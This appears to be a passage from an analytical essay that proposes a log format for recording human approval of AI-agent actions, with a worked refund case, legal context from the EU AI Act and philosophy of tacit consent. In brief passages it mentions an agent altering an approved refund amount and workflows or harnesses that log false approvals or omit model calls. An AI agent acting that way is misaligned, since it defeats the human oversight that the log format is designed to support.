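Deployers must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers, the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name. Six months is short for a dispute. The computer records showing that a lawyer reviewed Bock's complaint for four seconds were more than two years old when the court ruled on them.

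None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. According to its recitals, the reason was delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and companies may keep selling units of the same model. A hiring tool that went on sale in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 12. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

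The missing standards are still drafts. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging, covers capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that it had reached the final draft stage and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), relies on the international one. The European draft's table of contents lists a clause on "Natural persons involved in review" under remote biometric identification, but lists no clause with a similar title for other systems. A companion draft on human oversight was open for comment in Germany until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

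The internet draft by Kasselman and colleagues on identity management for AI agents is more useful for Meyer's company because it doesn't depend on the risk category. Under its rules, a confirmation in the agent's own interface is not by itself authorization, so the log must link Meyer's click to a permission from a separate server. But it too is only a draft, and its minimum audit fields omit the amount and the recipient.

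### How the request ended

The following format combines the better features of existing records with fixes for the failures that courts, inquiries and researchers have found. Nobody has tested it as a whole. Its most important field is `resolution`, which records how the request ended.

| Value | When the software writes it |
|---|---|
| `human_approval` | A person accepted the action as proposed |
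| `human_rejection` | A person refused it |
| `human_edit` | A person changed it and accepted the changed version |
| `bulk_act` | One click covered several actions that the person had not opened individually |
| `advance_rule` | The action matched a standing permission or a standing ban |
| `timeout` | A waiting period or deadline ended and the software applied a preset outcome |
| `fallback` | A component failed, or the system could not reach the reviewer, and the software applied a preset outcome |
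| `automated_reviewer` | Another program or AI model judged the action |
| `dismissed` | A person closed the request without answering |
| `error` | The request failed and the software applied no outcome |
| `unknown` | The software cannot tell how the request ended |

The list separates how a request ended from what happened to the action. A timeout can lead to a payment or a refusal, and both need the same value here. Without that separation, a programmer trying to record "approved after 15 minutes" could record the approval but not the timeout.

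Programmers need the value `unknown` so they can fill in the record honestly when they don't know the answer. The EU's content moderation database lacks this value. Because `unknown` is easy to abuse, a company should report how often it appears. But if auditors treat every `unknown` as a violation, programmers will quickly learn to pick another value.

### Who acted, and on what

The `decider` field holds the account of the person who made the decision. The software leaves it empty unless a person acted on this particular request. A separate `asked` field holds the account of the person who was supposed to answer (Meyer, in the refund case). The original log had one field for both.

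For a bulk signature, the log has a separate entry for the click, with Meyer's name. Each of the 212 refund entries refers to that entry and leaves `decider` empty, so a reader can count one act instead of 212.

The `shown` field stores what was on the screen when the approver answered, including the button text, so that a reader can check whether she could have refused and could tell what her click would do. For example, the field would show if her only options were "approve" and "remind me later".

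Three timestamps accompany it. `presented_at` is when the request reached Meyer's queue, `opened_at` is when its details appeared on her screen, and `acted_at` is when she clicked. When a coding agent interrupts its user with a full prompt, the first two times are the same. In Meyer's queue, they can be hours apart, and a request she never opens has no `opened_at`. Existing logs often keep only the time of the result, so a reader can't tell whether the decision took four seconds or four hours.

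`login` records how the person proved her identity (for instance by password, password and code, or passkey) and how long before the click she did so. A passkey check at 14:46 doesn't prove that Meyer was at the keyboard at 14:47, but it is much better evidence than a password that somebody entered at eight that morning.

The log also needs a fingerprint of the exact action she approved, made with the same kind of hash function that seals a log. The software hashes the order number, the amount, the recipient and any condition she attached. Before it pays, it hashes the action it is about to carry out and compares the two hashes. If the agent has changed €480 to €4,800 in the meantime, the hashes differ and her approval doesn't apply.

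The software must write every action in one fixed form before hashing it, since "4800" and "4,800.00" have different fingerprints. The text should include the request number so that one approval can't also match an identical refund next week. It should also include a random value, stored with the full record, so that someone who sees only the fingerprint can't work out the order number and amount by trying every likely combination. If Meyer edits the refund, the fingerprint must cover her version, and the agent's proposal must be stored beside it.

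### Rules, effects and writers

When no person made the decision, a `rule` field identifies the standing permission, timer or fallback that determined the outcome. It also records the rule's author and its version, since the rule may have changed since then.

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, point out that an audit log may record an agent's calls but not which authority permitted them. They argue that knowing who is logged in doesn't settle what that person or agent may do. Their design gives each delegated permission a scope, an expiry and a way to revoke it, and forbids an agent to pass on more authority than it received. They report no tests of the design. An approval log should store the scope and expiry with the rule. A reader could then see that Meyer's permission in March covered one wholesale customer, and whether it was still in force in June.

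A rule can also allow an action conditionally. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, a policy check returns a decision and a set of obligations, such as obtaining a person's approval or writing an audit entry. A log that stored only the decision, "allow", would look complete even if nobody had given the approval. The log therefore needs separate entries for the obligation and its fulfilment.

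`effect` records whether the software then carried out the action, blocked it, or tried and failed. This should come from the system where the effect takes place, such as the payment service for a refund. An approved action may never run, and a rejected one may run anyway, so the answer to the approval request is poor evidence of what happened.

Finally, each entry names the system that wrote it. A click recorded by the approval screen is better evidence than one the workflow inferred from a status change. Auditors can also use the name to distinguish entries written by an independent system from those in which the company's own software recorded its own actions.

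### When the log may name a decider

These fields are based on the rule that the log may name a person as the decider only if she performed an authenticated act on that exact action, after the software had shown it to her and before the outcome took effect.

It can be written so that software can check it. Let *p* be the person named, *x* the action whose outcome the log records, and *H* the hash function. The `decider` field may contain *p* only if the log holds an act *e* for which all of the following are true:

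- *p*'s account performed *e* in an authenticated session.
- *H*(the action that *e* answered) = *H*(*x*).
- *t*(opened) ≤ *t*(*e*) < *t*(effect).

For an approval, *t*(effect) is when the action ran. For a rejection, it is when the software closed the request.

Meyer's refund fails because there is no act *e*. Her Friday signature fails the time comparison because the rejections went out on Tuesday. If she ticked "do not ask again" in March, that act was authenticated, but it concerned a rule, so its fingerprint doesn't match the June refund. A bulk click fails because the refunds have no opening time.

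The database can enforce this by refusing to store a name when the conditions aren't met. This is stricter than the usual format check, which accepts any name in a name field, but it still tests only whether the fields agree with each other. If timer code also fills in `opened_at` and `acted_at`, a false record will pass, so the approval screen, not the workflow, has to write those times.

The rule sets a necessary condition for naming someone in the log. A reviewer who opens a refund and clicks "approve" four seconds later meets that condition, so the log should name her. Adding a minimum reading time would be a mistake, because the log would then leave out her name as if she had not acted, when the complaint about her is that she acted carelessly.

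The law sometimes allows approval after the event. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, police who use biometric software to search recorded footage for a suspect must ask a judicial or administrative authority for permission, but they may ask up to 48 hours late. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the data linked to it. Late permission is a real decision about whether the search may continue, but not about whether it began. It should therefore have a separate log entry that records who decided and when, and the original entry should stay unchanged.

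### The refund entry, corrected

Suppose that F. Lang, who runs customer service, introduced the 15-minute rule. With shortened times and fingerprints, the record of Meyer's refund would look like this:

```json
{
  "request": "r-20931",
  "action": "refund EUR 4800.00, order 58114",
  "resolution": "timeout",
  "decider": null,
  "asked": "j.meyer",
  "no_objection": false,
  "presented_at": "14:32:05",
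  "opened_at": null,
  "acted_at": null,
  "shown": null,
  "login": null,
  "approved_hash": null,
  "rule": {"id": "refund-wait", "version": 3, "author": "f.lang"},
  "effect": {"status": "paid", "hash": "9f2c41", "at": "14:47:06"},
  "written_by": {
    "presented_at, opened_at, acted_at, shown, login": "approval-screen",
    "effect": "payment-service",
    "other fields": "workflow"
  }
}
```

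A `null` value means the event did not happen. If the approval screen was offline and nobody knows whether Meyer opened the request, the field should contain "unknown" instead. The special value in securities reports serves a similar purpose.

An auditor who samples this refund would find that the control failed, because the company's policy requires a manager's approval and nobody gave one. She would also see whom to ask about it. The company could then change the policy if it finds the 15-minute rule sensible, or keep the policy and remove the timer. It would not have learned from the original entry that it needed to make this decision.

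Software can display an accurate record in a misleading way. A monthly report with two columns, "j.meyer" and "paid", would suggest that J. Meyer approved a payment that went through because Meyer didn't answer. Adding a label may not fix this. In a case involving an American law firm, a court gave no effect to the disclaimer on the back of the firm's letter. The display should put the resolution first: "Paid after 15 minutes without an answer. Asked: J. Meyer."

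### When silence means "no objection"

The `no_objection` field, which is `false` in the record above, is needed because some companies deliberately give managers a period in which to veto an action. A manager who reads a proposal and lets the period run out may be content with it, and recording only a timeout would lose that information.

In "Tacit Consent and Political Obligation" (1976), the philosopher A. John Simmons set out when silence can count as consent. He thought that most people do not agree to obey a government by continuing to live under it, because nobody ever puts the choice to them. His example of real tacit consent is a board meeting where the chairman proposes to move the next meeting, asks for objections and hears none. Simmons sets five conditions for the members' silence to count as consent, and they carry over fairly directly to an approval request.

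| Simmons's condition | What it requires of a veto window |
|---|---|
| The situation clearly calls for consent or dissent, and the person is aware of this | She opened the request before the window closed, and it said that silence would let the action go ahead |
| There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and she knows how to object | The window was long enough to read the case, and the screen showed how to refuse |
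| She knows when the period ends | The screen showed the deadline |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | She could refuse with a click, without having to complete a long form |
| Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for her | The company does not punish managers for refusals |

Simmons argues that people need easy and harmless ways to object, and gives the example of a chairman who asks dissenters to signal by cutting off an arm. If office software requires a manager to write a page of reasons for each refusal, and her bonus depends on quick refunds, she has also lost some of her freedom to object.

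The `no_objection` field may be true only if all five conditions hold. The approval screen can supply the opening time, the deadline and the means of refusal. Whether 15 minutes is reasonable depends on the case and on the reviewer's other work. The consequences of refusing don't appear in any log, so someone has to find them by checking the company's targets and asking the staff. Meyer never opened the refund, so `no_objection` can't be true in that case, whatever the company's targets are.

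An expired veto window should never appear as an approval. Simmons regards silence under these conditions as genuine consent, which would make "approved" a fair description, but his chairman can see that the members around the table are awake. A log can show only that the request was open on Meyer's screen, which would also be true if she had opened it and walked away. Recording "no objection" also lets a reader conclude that she consented if the circumstances support it, without hiding the fact that she said nothing, as "approved" would.

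The AI Act makes a similar distinction for lawmakers' own decisions. It lets the Commission fill in certain details through delegated acts. Under Article 97(6), as the European Union amended it in July 2026, such an act takes effect if "no objection has been expressed" by Parliament or the Council within three months, or sooner if both inform the Commission that they will not object. Either can extend the period by three months. The Act thus treats an expired period and a positive statement as different events with the same legal result, and it calls neither an approval.

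### Testing the format against known failures

The table shows what the format would have revealed about one failure from each kind of evidence. This assumes that the software filled in the fields accurately, which might not have been true at some of these organisations.

| Failure | What the format would have exposed | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| European courts: Uber could not show that its reviewers did more than a symbolic check | Whether two employees opened each driver's file and acted before the account closed | Whether they were willing to disagree with the software |
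| Australian courts: the tax office sent Pintarich a letter that its officer had not read | No opening time for the finished letter | What the officer had concluded about the interest |
| Inquiries and press: Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches | One click linked to dozens of denials, with no patient file opened | Whether a particular denial was medically right |
| Clinical logs: doctors chose "will monitor" and no test followed | Nothing, unless the software treats the promised test as an action with its own record | Whether the doctor forgot or never intended to order it |
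| Reviewer experiments: most testers approved a dangerous command | That the command was on the screen, and for how long | Whether they had read or understood it |
| Public registers: X marked all its early moderation decisions as not automated | Any decision without a moderator's click, because the database would refuse the label | Clicks and times that X's own software had made up |
| Agent software: an n8n workflow wrote "Approved" after a person chose "Reject" | A human rejection next to an action that ran | Which programming error caused it |
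| Formal proofs and log tests: a harness left model calls out of its record | Nothing, because a missing record has no fields to check | The omission, until someone compared it with a second log |

The format is most useful for establishing whether a person acted and in what order events happened. It adds little for the clinicians, whose clicks were real and correctly recorded. An organisation whose main problem is hurried reviewers would learn more by planting errors for them to catch than by adding fields to the record. No format can help with actions that were never logged.

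The row on Uber also shows how accurate fields could help a company that reviews cases carefully. If Uber's team had reviewed the drivers' cases that way, records of when it opened each case and which drivers it cleared would have been much more persuasive than a description of the procedure.

### Gaming, cost and privacy

Once auditors check `opened_at`, somebody will find a way to fill it without reviewing the case. Reviewers may open each case for a moment and close it again. An easier way is for a manager to request a screen that opens the next case automatically after each click. Every case would then have an opening time, and every entry would pass the rule for naming a decider.

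This is a serious objection, and better fields can't fully answer it, but gaming them takes more than a default value. If reviewers open and close 400 files in ten minutes, the recorded times will show that they couldn't have read them, and an auditor can find a setting that opens cases automatically. The company should also avoid setting targets for these fields, because reviewers told to open 95% of cases will open 95% whether or not they read them.

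The software fills in all these fields without asking the reviewer anything, so cost is a fairly weak objection to keeping them. Each record takes about a kilobyte, or roughly 365 megabytes a year at 1,000 refunds a day. Saving a 200-kilobyte picture of every screen would take 73 gigabytes a year, but storing the displayed text with the version of the screen design would take far less. Programming would cost more than storage, because the approval screen and the payment service have to report events separately, and someone has to test the timeout and the fallback as well as the two buttons.

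A company doesn't need to keep the full record for every action. A coding agent may read hundreds of files in an afternoon, and the resolution, rule and effect are enough for each read. Payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and decisions about people warrant all the fields, because mistakes there are expensive or hard to undo. The `resolution` field is worth keeping in every record, since it takes up only a few bytes and prevents the worst errors.

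Reviewers have a stronger objection than their employers do, because a log of when Meyer opened each request, how long she looked at it and when she clicked also records her working day minute by minute. A supervisor could use it to find out when she takes breaks. This surveillance can still harm reviewers even though the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and the GDPR applies to the log whatever the system's risk category.

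The company can limit how widely reviewers are identified by giving each user of the record only the information they need. An auditor who samples refunds needs to know that one authorised person opened and approved each of them, and a code in place of the reviewer's name is enough. Only someone investigating a specific case needs the key that links codes to names. Supervisors can receive figures for the whole team. Customers generally don't need the reviewer's name, and the Court of Justice took a similar view of bank employees in *Pankki S*.

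A reviewer benefits if the company deletes her click times early, but a customer who sues two years later will want them. As a compromise, the company could delete the click times once the period for challenging a decision has passed, and keep the resolution, the rule and the effect for as long as it keeps its accounts. If a dispute has begun, the company must keep everything relevant to it.

### Blame for people without power

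A more accurate log could also make matters worse for the person it names. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but Elish argues that the operator, by absorbing the blame, protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

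One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water. A control-room light showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Much of the early blame fell on them. An approval log has the same defect if it records the instruction to pay but not the payment itself.

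The corrected refund record protects Meyer because it shows that she never saw the request. It would protect her less if she had approved the refund after four seconds, with sixty other requests waiting. Her name would be in the `decider` field, backed by a passkey and a fingerprint, and the company would have stronger evidence against her than it has today. Even with an accurate log, it would be unfair to blame her if she had no time to read the case and no real freedom to refuse.

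The fields already contain some of the missing context. Anyone can use the times when requests arrived and ended to work out how many were waiting when she clicked. The stored screen shows what she could have known and which choices she had. If it left out the customer's earlier replacement, whoever designed the screen is at fault. Her lawyer should have the same access to these details as the company's lawyer.

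The record can't show that a reviewer's supervisor complained whenever she rejected a refund. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to give overseers authority and support. A company outside its scope could adopt the same standard by stating in writing how many cases a reviewer should handle and what she may refuse, then comparing that policy with the log. If the policy allows 100 cases a day and the log shows 400, the company has documented its own failure, which is one reason it may prefer not to write the policy.

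Naming the author of a rule carries a similar risk. The person who typed "approve after 15 minutes" into the settings may be a junior programmer carrying out an instruction, and a careless investigator could shift the blame from Meyer to her. The `author` field should therefore name the person who had the authority to adopt the rule, here Lang, and the programmer's change should be recorded separately. This requires Lang to approve the rule before it takes effect, through a request that someone has to open and answer.
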